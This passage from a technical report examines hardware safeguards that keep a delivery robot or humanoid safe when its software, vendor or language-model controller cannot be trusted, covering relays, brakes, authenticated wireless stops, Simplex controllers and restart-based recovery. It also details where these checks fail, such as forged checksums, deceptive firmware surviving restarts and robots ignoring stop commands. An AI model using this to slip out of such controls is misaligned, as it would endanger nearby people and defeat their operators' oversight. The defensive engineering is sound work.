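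ARI adds its recording code when a developer compiles the program from source, so an operator who has only the finished firmware would need the vendor's help. The operator can easily ask this of an honest vendor whose robots might be attacked, but ARI offers little protection against a vendor that wants to deceive.

Two systems from 2026 address some of these limits. *ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that attestation of this kind detects attacks too late for real-time control. Its system runs faster checks on the device and leaves the most thorough ones to a remote computer. In tests on robotic vehicle autopilots, the overhead stayed within real-time limits.

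Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *TAT* that evidence about a program's execution does not show how a robot arm moved. Their system combines a record of motion events with measurements from the joints to check that the arm followed its intended path. This check is much closer to what the delivery robot's operator wants to know, provided the joint measurements are true. The system added at most 0.14% to the running time and 2.30% to memory use. An earlier system, *PAtt* (Ghaeini, Chan and colleagues, 2019), also linked attestation to physical sensor data.

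Attestation can make measurements more trustworthy. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) is about proving that a cheap and possibly compromised chip ran a particular program. Such a proof could show that a speed reading came from the approved sensor program and that nothing altered it on the way. The operator could use these proofs on its own add-on sensor, because it chooses that sensor's hardware and program.

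The evidence must also arrive in time. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of communication between vehicles and roadside equipment, requires evidence to be valid, recent and complete before a physical deadline. It finds that the interval between attestations matters about as much as the delay in reaching a decision, and that operators can shorten the interval without new hardware. If the delivery robot attests every ten seconds, an intruder who takes over just after one check could drive it 15 metres at full speed before the next.

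## Stops and limits that do not rely on the robot's software

A corridor camera can show that the delivery robot is ignoring its speed limit, but it can't stop the robot. A robot that ignores speed commands can also ignore stop commands, so the operator needs equipment that halts or restrains it whatever its software does.

### Cutting power and limiting energy

The most direct way to stop the robot is with a relay, an electrically operated switch, in the cable between the battery and the motor electronics. When the relay opens, the motors lose power, and no firmware can restore it. This assumes that the robot has no second battery and no wire that bypasses the relay. An electrician can check for both, which is much easier than searching firmware for hidden code.

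A robot without power still coasts. If friction slows the delivery robot by 0.2 m/s², it rolls 5.6 metres from full speed. Spring-applied brakes shorten that distance. An electric current holds them open against their springs, so they close when the current stops. That current must also pass through the relay, because if the firmware can feed the brakes from another supply, it can hold them open after the motors have lost power.

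Relays sometimes stick, so safety engineers use two and monitor both. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens reference design that cuts power with two contactors, which are heavy-duty relays. The estimated rate of dangerous failures from the emergency button through to the contactors is $7.35 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, or about one in 15,500 years of continuous use. That estimate covers only parts that fail by chance, so it does not account for someone rewiring the contactors.

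Mechanical limits work even when nobody detects a problem. If the delivery robot weighs 40 kg, its kinetic energy is 45 joules at 1.5 m/s and 5 joules at 0.5 m/s. If its gears let the wheels turn at most 1.6 times a second, no command could make it exceed its speed limit on a level floor. A device that caps motor power at 20 watts would allow higher speeds, but the robot would need at least 2.25 seconds to reach 1.5 m/s from rest, which would give a monitor time to react. Feng and colleagues point to ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots that lists limits on force, pressure and energy for contact with people.

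A fence keeps people and the robot apart if the robot cannot break through it and opening the gate cuts the robot's power. Fences suit factories better than office corridors. An area scanner sweeps a laser across the floor and can open the relay when someone enters a preset zone.

| Measure | What it limits | What must still work | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay in the motor supply | How long the motors can push | The contacts, the wiring and whatever triggers the relay | Safety equipment maker; an integrator fits it |
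| Spring-applied brakes | How far the robot rolls | The springs, the pads, the tyres' grip and the wiring through the relay | Brake maker, usually through the robot's vendor |
| Gearing or a power cap | Speed or acceleration | The gears or the cap | Vendor or integrator; the operator can measure the result |
| Low mass | Collision energy | A limit on the load | Vendor; the operator can weigh the robot |
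| Fence | Where people can meet the robot | The fence and the gate switch | Operator or integrator |
| Area scanner | When the stop begins | The scanner, its zone settings, a clear view and the relay | Safety equipment maker; an integrator sets it up |

A dishonest vendor cannot easily fake a robot's weight or top gear ratio, because the operator can check both without the vendor's help. The brakes need more care, so the operator should test them by opening the relay at full speed and repeat the test as the pads wear.

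### From stopping distance to sensing distance

A robot moves at full speed until the brakes engage, and then slows down. With speed $v$, reaction time $t_r$ and braking deceleration $a$, its stopping distance is:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 1.5 m/s, the delivery robot takes 0.9 metres to stop. It travels 0.15 metres during the 0.1-second reaction time before the brakes engage, and 0.75 metres while braking at 1.5 m/s². If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the stopping distance is 1.65 metres.

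A scanner that detects people at 0.9 metres would protect only someone standing still. Ding and colleagues explain that ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective equipment, assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. The delivery robot takes 1.1 seconds to stop, and in that time a person covers 1.76 metres. The scanner must therefore detect people at this distance or more:

$$d_{\text{sense}} = d_{\text{stop}} + 1.6\left(t_r + \frac{v}{a}\right)$$

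The next table shows how much the reaction time matters. The two language model times come from *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, which measured the median time to handle an operator's command.

| What triggers the stop | Speed | Reaction time | Stopping distance | Sensing distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner and relay | 0.5 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.13 m | 0.83 m |
| Scanner and relay | 1.5 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.90 m | 2.66 m |
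| Mismatch alarm from the last section, then the relay | 1.5 m/s | 0.6 s | 1.65 m | 4.21 m |
| Small language model on a local computer | 1.5 m/s | 1.26 s | 2.64 m | 6.26 m |
| Language model in the cloud | 1.5 m/s | 4.4 s | 7.35 m | 15.99 m |

The benchmark paper concludes that simple, predictable monitors should enforce urgent limits and that the language model should handle only decisions that can be made at the pace of a conversation. The table supports this conclusion. The clear view along an office corridor may be shorter than 16 metres.

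The operator also has to choose between the zones in the first two rows. A zone of 2.66 metres is safe at any speed the robot can reach, but it would stop the robot constantly in a busy corridor. A zone of 0.83 metres is safe only if the robot is really driving no faster than 0.5 m/s. Some scanners can switch between zones, but the speed reading that selects the zone must not come from the robot's own software. If the software reported 0.5 m/s while the robot was driving at 1.5 m/s, the scanner would select a zone that was too small. A separate speed sensor on an unpowered wheel would solve this.

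### Wireless stops and the black channel

A stop button in an app is useful for everyday work, but it relies on the robot's software to receive the message, interpret it and brake the motors. A robot body that has been compromised or built to deceive can therefore ignore the message. The flaws in the Vision 60's app show that an outsider can also lock the operator out of such a button.

A wireless stop can work without relying on the robot's software if a separate receiver opens the relay directly. The receiver should hold the relay closed only while valid messages keep arriving, so that a dead battery or a jammed signal also stops the robot.

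Factories already send stop signals over ordinary networks in a similar way. They treat the network as a *black channel*, which may lose, delay, repeat or damage any message, and rely on the devices at each end to detect errors. In PROFIsafe, a common protocol for this, messages carry a sequence number and a checksum, and the receiver runs a timer. If a message is missing, out of order or damaged, the receiver puts the machine into its safe state. Because the devices do this checking, the cables, radios and switches between them need no safety rating.

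A checksum is a short number that both ends calculate from the message with a public formula. If random interference scrambles a message, a 32-bit checksum has about one chance in 4.3 billion of still matching. But an attacker who changes "stop" to "run" can use the same formula to calculate a matching checksum every time. *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022), which discusses a wireless standard for factory sensors, says that safety protocols deal mainly with random errors and lack the cryptography that would protect them against attackers.

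*Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) describes a protocol that keeps the checksum for random errors and adds a message authentication code, a similar number that nobody can calculate without a secret key. Encryption also changes the safety calculation because one damaged bit can turn a whole block of the decrypted message into random bits, each with a 50% chance of being wrong. According to the 2022 paper, safety protocols should therefore remain reliable even when half of all bits are wrong, the worst case in the railway communication standard EN 50159.

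With an authenticated protocol and a separate receiver, an intruder on the network can jam the signal, but jamming can only make the delivery robot stop. The guarantee then depends on the secret key, the receiver and the relay. If the robot's own computer is the receiver, it can ignore an authentic stop message.

### A simple controller that can take over

An emergency stop every time the vendor's software misbehaves may be too disruptive, and some machines cannot simply stop. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes an alternative called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a decision module watches the machine's physical state and switches to a safety controller before that state becomes dangerous. The safety controller is simple enough for engineers to verify and can keep the machine safe, though it may not do the machine's job well.

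On the delivery robot, the vendor's navigation software would be the complex controller. The decision module could let it drive while the nearest person is beyond the sensing distance, and otherwise give control of the motors to a safety controller that brakes or applies a barrier function. Nobody has to trust the navigation software, but the safety controller, the decision module, their sensors and their connection to the motors must all work.

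Early versions of Simplex ran the complex controller, the safety controller and the decision module on one computer, where an intruder could reach all three. Later versions moved the safety controller and the decision module to a separate chip. Mohan and colleagues kept that separation and also used the chip to time the complex controller. Control programs tend to do the same work in every cycle, so the chip can detect extra code by the extra time it takes.

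The researchers tested this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motorised cart keeps upright by moving back and forth. An ordinary PC ran the complex controller 50 times a second. The chip read the sensors and drove the motor itself, so every command from the PC had to go through it. After the first few cycles, the control program's running time stayed within a band of about 0.6 microseconds, and the chip treated any time outside the band as an intrusion. The researchers inserted loops of arithmetic instead of real malware.

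That precision required turning off interrupts, keeping other programs off the controller's processor core and shutting down a neighbouring core. The method also assumes simple control code, trusted access to the chip, and rare updates that engineers install on site. A robot that navigates with neural networks and installs updates over the internet meets few of these conditions. The timing check also would not expose a dishonest vendor, because deceptive code present from the start would be part of the normal timing. The check on the physical state is more valuable than the timing check for an untrusted body, because it doesn't depend on why the robot is heading for someone.

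### Restarting from a clean copy

Restart-based protection needs less extra hardware and still tolerates an intruder with full control of the software. The method in *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2018) relies on inertia, which means even an attacker needs some time to push a machine from a safe state into a dangerous one. Restarting the computer from a clean copy within that time interrupts the attack before the machine becomes dangerous.

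A separate timer triggers each restart, and the software can set it only once per cycle. The computer loads its program from read-only memory and keeps its network connections off. While it is isolated, a safety controller steadies the machine and another program calculates when the next restart must come. Only then does the computer reconnect and resume normal work. The calculation has to satisfy three conditions:

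1. The machine cannot reach an unsafe state before the next restart is complete, whatever an attacker commands.
2. The safety controller can then keep it out of unsafe states while it recovers.
3. The recovery ends in a state from which the safety controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely.

If no restart time satisfies them, the computer stays isolated and the safety controller keeps moving the machine away from danger.

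For the delivery robot, suppose a person stands still at distance $D$, a restart takes 0.39 seconds, and the wheels keep following their last command until it ends. The next restart must begin after at most $\delta$ seconds, where:

$$D \ge 1.5\,(\delta + 0.39) + 0.75$$

The last term is the braking distance. When the person is five metres away, the robot can work for 2.4 seconds before it has to restart. At two metres it has 0.4 seconds, and at 1.3 metres it has none.

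Abdi and colleagues measured the 0.39-second restart time on a small control computer. They used the computer to run a laboratory model of a helicopter, which swings on a stand, and a simulated warehouse heating system. The time an attacker needs to do damage differs greatly between the two systems.

| | Model helicopter | Warehouse heating |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe state | The rotors hit the surface below | The room leaves the range of 20 to 30 °C |
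| Longest safe time between restarts | 1.23 seconds | 6,235 seconds |
| Normal controller's share of the time, with restarts | 51.2% | 99.9% (2017 version) |

An earlier paper, *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017), describes the attacks in more detail. In separate tests, the researchers stopped the helicopter's controller, gave it false sensor readings, and switched off the rotors as soon as the network came back. The helicopter never hit the surface, but under the third attack it spent nearly all its time restarting and recovering, and made no progress along its route. An intruder could therefore still prevent the delivery robot from making deliveries.

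The 2018 paper also tests a version without constant restarts. It uses TrustZone, a feature of some processors that reserves a protected area for trusted programs. Switching to that area takes less than 12 microseconds, so the helicopter's normal controller could run 85.1% of the time. However, the operator must also trust the protected area and the software in it.

Both versions assume that the original software is not malicious, that the sensors and motors can be trusted, and that the attacker has no physical access. They therefore defend against a body whose software is compromised later. If the vendor built the deception into the firmware, every restart reloads it. An intruder's changes to the stored copy also survive a restart, as *Enabling Secure Boot for Real-Time Restart-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hounsinou, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021) points out. The paper proposes that the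 computer verify its software before starting it. Robots that accept updates over the internet need this check most, because their storage cannot be read-only in the sense Abdi and colleagues intend.

### A language model with a separate safety path

One design from 2026 pairs a language model with a fast safety system, and keeps the model out of the fast part. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, have the model read ISO 13849, a standard for safety-related control systems, while engineers are designing the system. The model turns the text into a rule about distance, which the engineers check:

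$$d \ge v_{\max}\,T + 1.5\,d_{\text{brake}}$$

Here $T$ is the time from camera image to stop signal, $v_{\max}$ is the highest speed at which person and robot can approach each other, and $d_{\text{brake}}$ is the braking distance. Two small computers apply the rule independently. Each checks camera images for people and can signal a stop. They also monitor each other's status messages and supply voltage.

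Over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, the computers took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average to produce a signal, and 58 milliseconds at worst. These times exclude braking. The researchers also caused faults on purpose:

| Fault | Time to detect it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| The image-processing chip hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| The supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 39.5 s |
| Status messages stop | 52 ms | 39.6 s |
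| A sensor fails | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |

The second computer keeps working while the first recovers, as long as only one has failed. Recovery can take almost 40 seconds, during which the delivery robot would cover nearly 60 metres at full speed, so a restart-based design needs a small controller that restarts quickly.

The rule would be too weak for the delivery robot. For a person walking towards the robot, the worst signal time and a braking distance of 0.75 metres, the rule gives a minimum distance of 1.3 metres. The calculation above gives 2.5 metres because it includes how far the person walks during the second the robot spends braking. The difference is small for a fixed arm that stops almost at once. Engineers therefore have to check that a rule written by a language model suits the particular machine, even if the model read the standard accurately.

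The researchers do not claim certification, although the paper's full title calls the design "ISO-compliant". They describe a path towards performance level d, the second highest of the five levels in ISO 13849. They measured timing but do not report how often the cameras miss people. The two computers are identical, so a blind spot in the image software or a flaw that an intruder can exploit would probably affect both. The design is a good example of how to divide the work, because it uses the language model where there is time for it to reason and for people to check its output. The design's stop signal would still have to open a relay to protect against an untrusted body.

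### When cutting power makes the robot fall

A wheeled robot comes to rest when it loses power, but a walking humanoid falls over. If a 40 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops half a metre, the fall releases about 196 joules, more than four times the kinetic energy of the delivery robot at full speed. Safety engineering normally assumes that a machine without power is safe, but a balancing robot is safe only while its software keeps it upright. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap".

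Researchers built a work cell for a Unitree G1 EDU to find out how much standard safety equipment could do. The robot carried small cubes inside an area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it, guarded the open side. A safety-rated industrial controller received its signal and sent a stop message over wireless PROFIsafe. A program on the G1's own computer received the message and sent the balancing software a request to make the robot stand still.

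| Step | Time | Can established methods certify it? |
|---|---|---|
| The light curtain detects someone | 11 ms | Yes |
| The input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Yes |
| The industrial controller responds | 15–40 ms | Yes |
| The message crosses the wireless link | 30–39 ms; the timer allows up to 192 ms | Yes |
| The G1's computer receives it | 5–20 ms | No |
| The G1 comes to a balanced standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | No |

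Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, but if the wireless link takes the full 192 milliseconds, the steps add up to 1.27 seconds. A walking person covers two metres in that time. The slowest step depends on Unitree's software. Its duration varies with the robot's stride, because a robot with one foot in the air has to put it down before it can stand still, and an abrupt halt can cause a fall.

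The researchers interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, and every time the G1 came to a stop within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and stayed upright. That is encouraging for a robot that is working properly, but with only 12 trials the true failure rate could be as high as about 22%. The trials also provide little evidence about a G1 controlled by an intruder, as in Laflamme's attacks, because it could keep walking when the connection is cut.

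For an untrusted humanoid, a compromise is to request a controlled stop and then cut the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the robot has obeyed. With a two-second delay, a robot that keeps walking at 1.5 m/s covers three metres before it falls. The fall adds roughly the robot's height, so a humanoid 1.3 metres tall could hit someone more than four metres away. The power cut limits how long the robot can keep moving under power, but only a fence or a large empty area protects people from the fall. A wheeled robot is much easier to make safe, where it can do the job.

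### What the standards cover

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, appeared in a revised edition in 2025. Together with ISO/TS 15066, it defines four ways for people and robots to share a space, which Ding and colleagues list:

- The robot stops and stays stopped while a person is in its area, and a safety-rated monitor checks that it does.
- A person guides the robot by hand.
- The robot slows down or stops as people get closer.
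- The robot limits its power and force, so that contact does not injure anyone.

All four methods assume that a robot can reach a safe state by stopping or losing power, so they do not show how to stop a humanoid safely. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO adds that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots that move around. The delivery robot works in an office, so ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, is a closer match. A final draft of its second edition was awaiting approval in June 2026.

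ISO 25785-1, a new draft standard for robots that must balance, covers industrial robots on legs or wheels that "could become unstable in the absence of power", according to ISO's summary. It had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026, and a second part on integrating them into workplaces is planned. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a robot parts supplier that takes part in the work, gives July 2025 as the start of a three-year schedule, which suggests publication around mid-2028. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home.

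China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027 (Beijing Daily, *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*, 2026). They recommend a maximum of 0.5 m/s near people, the same limit as the delivery robot's. Under the same standards, a humanoid without a load should be able to walk at 1 m/s or more on flat ground. Such a robot can walk at least twice as fast as it should near people, so its mechanics cannot keep it within the limit.
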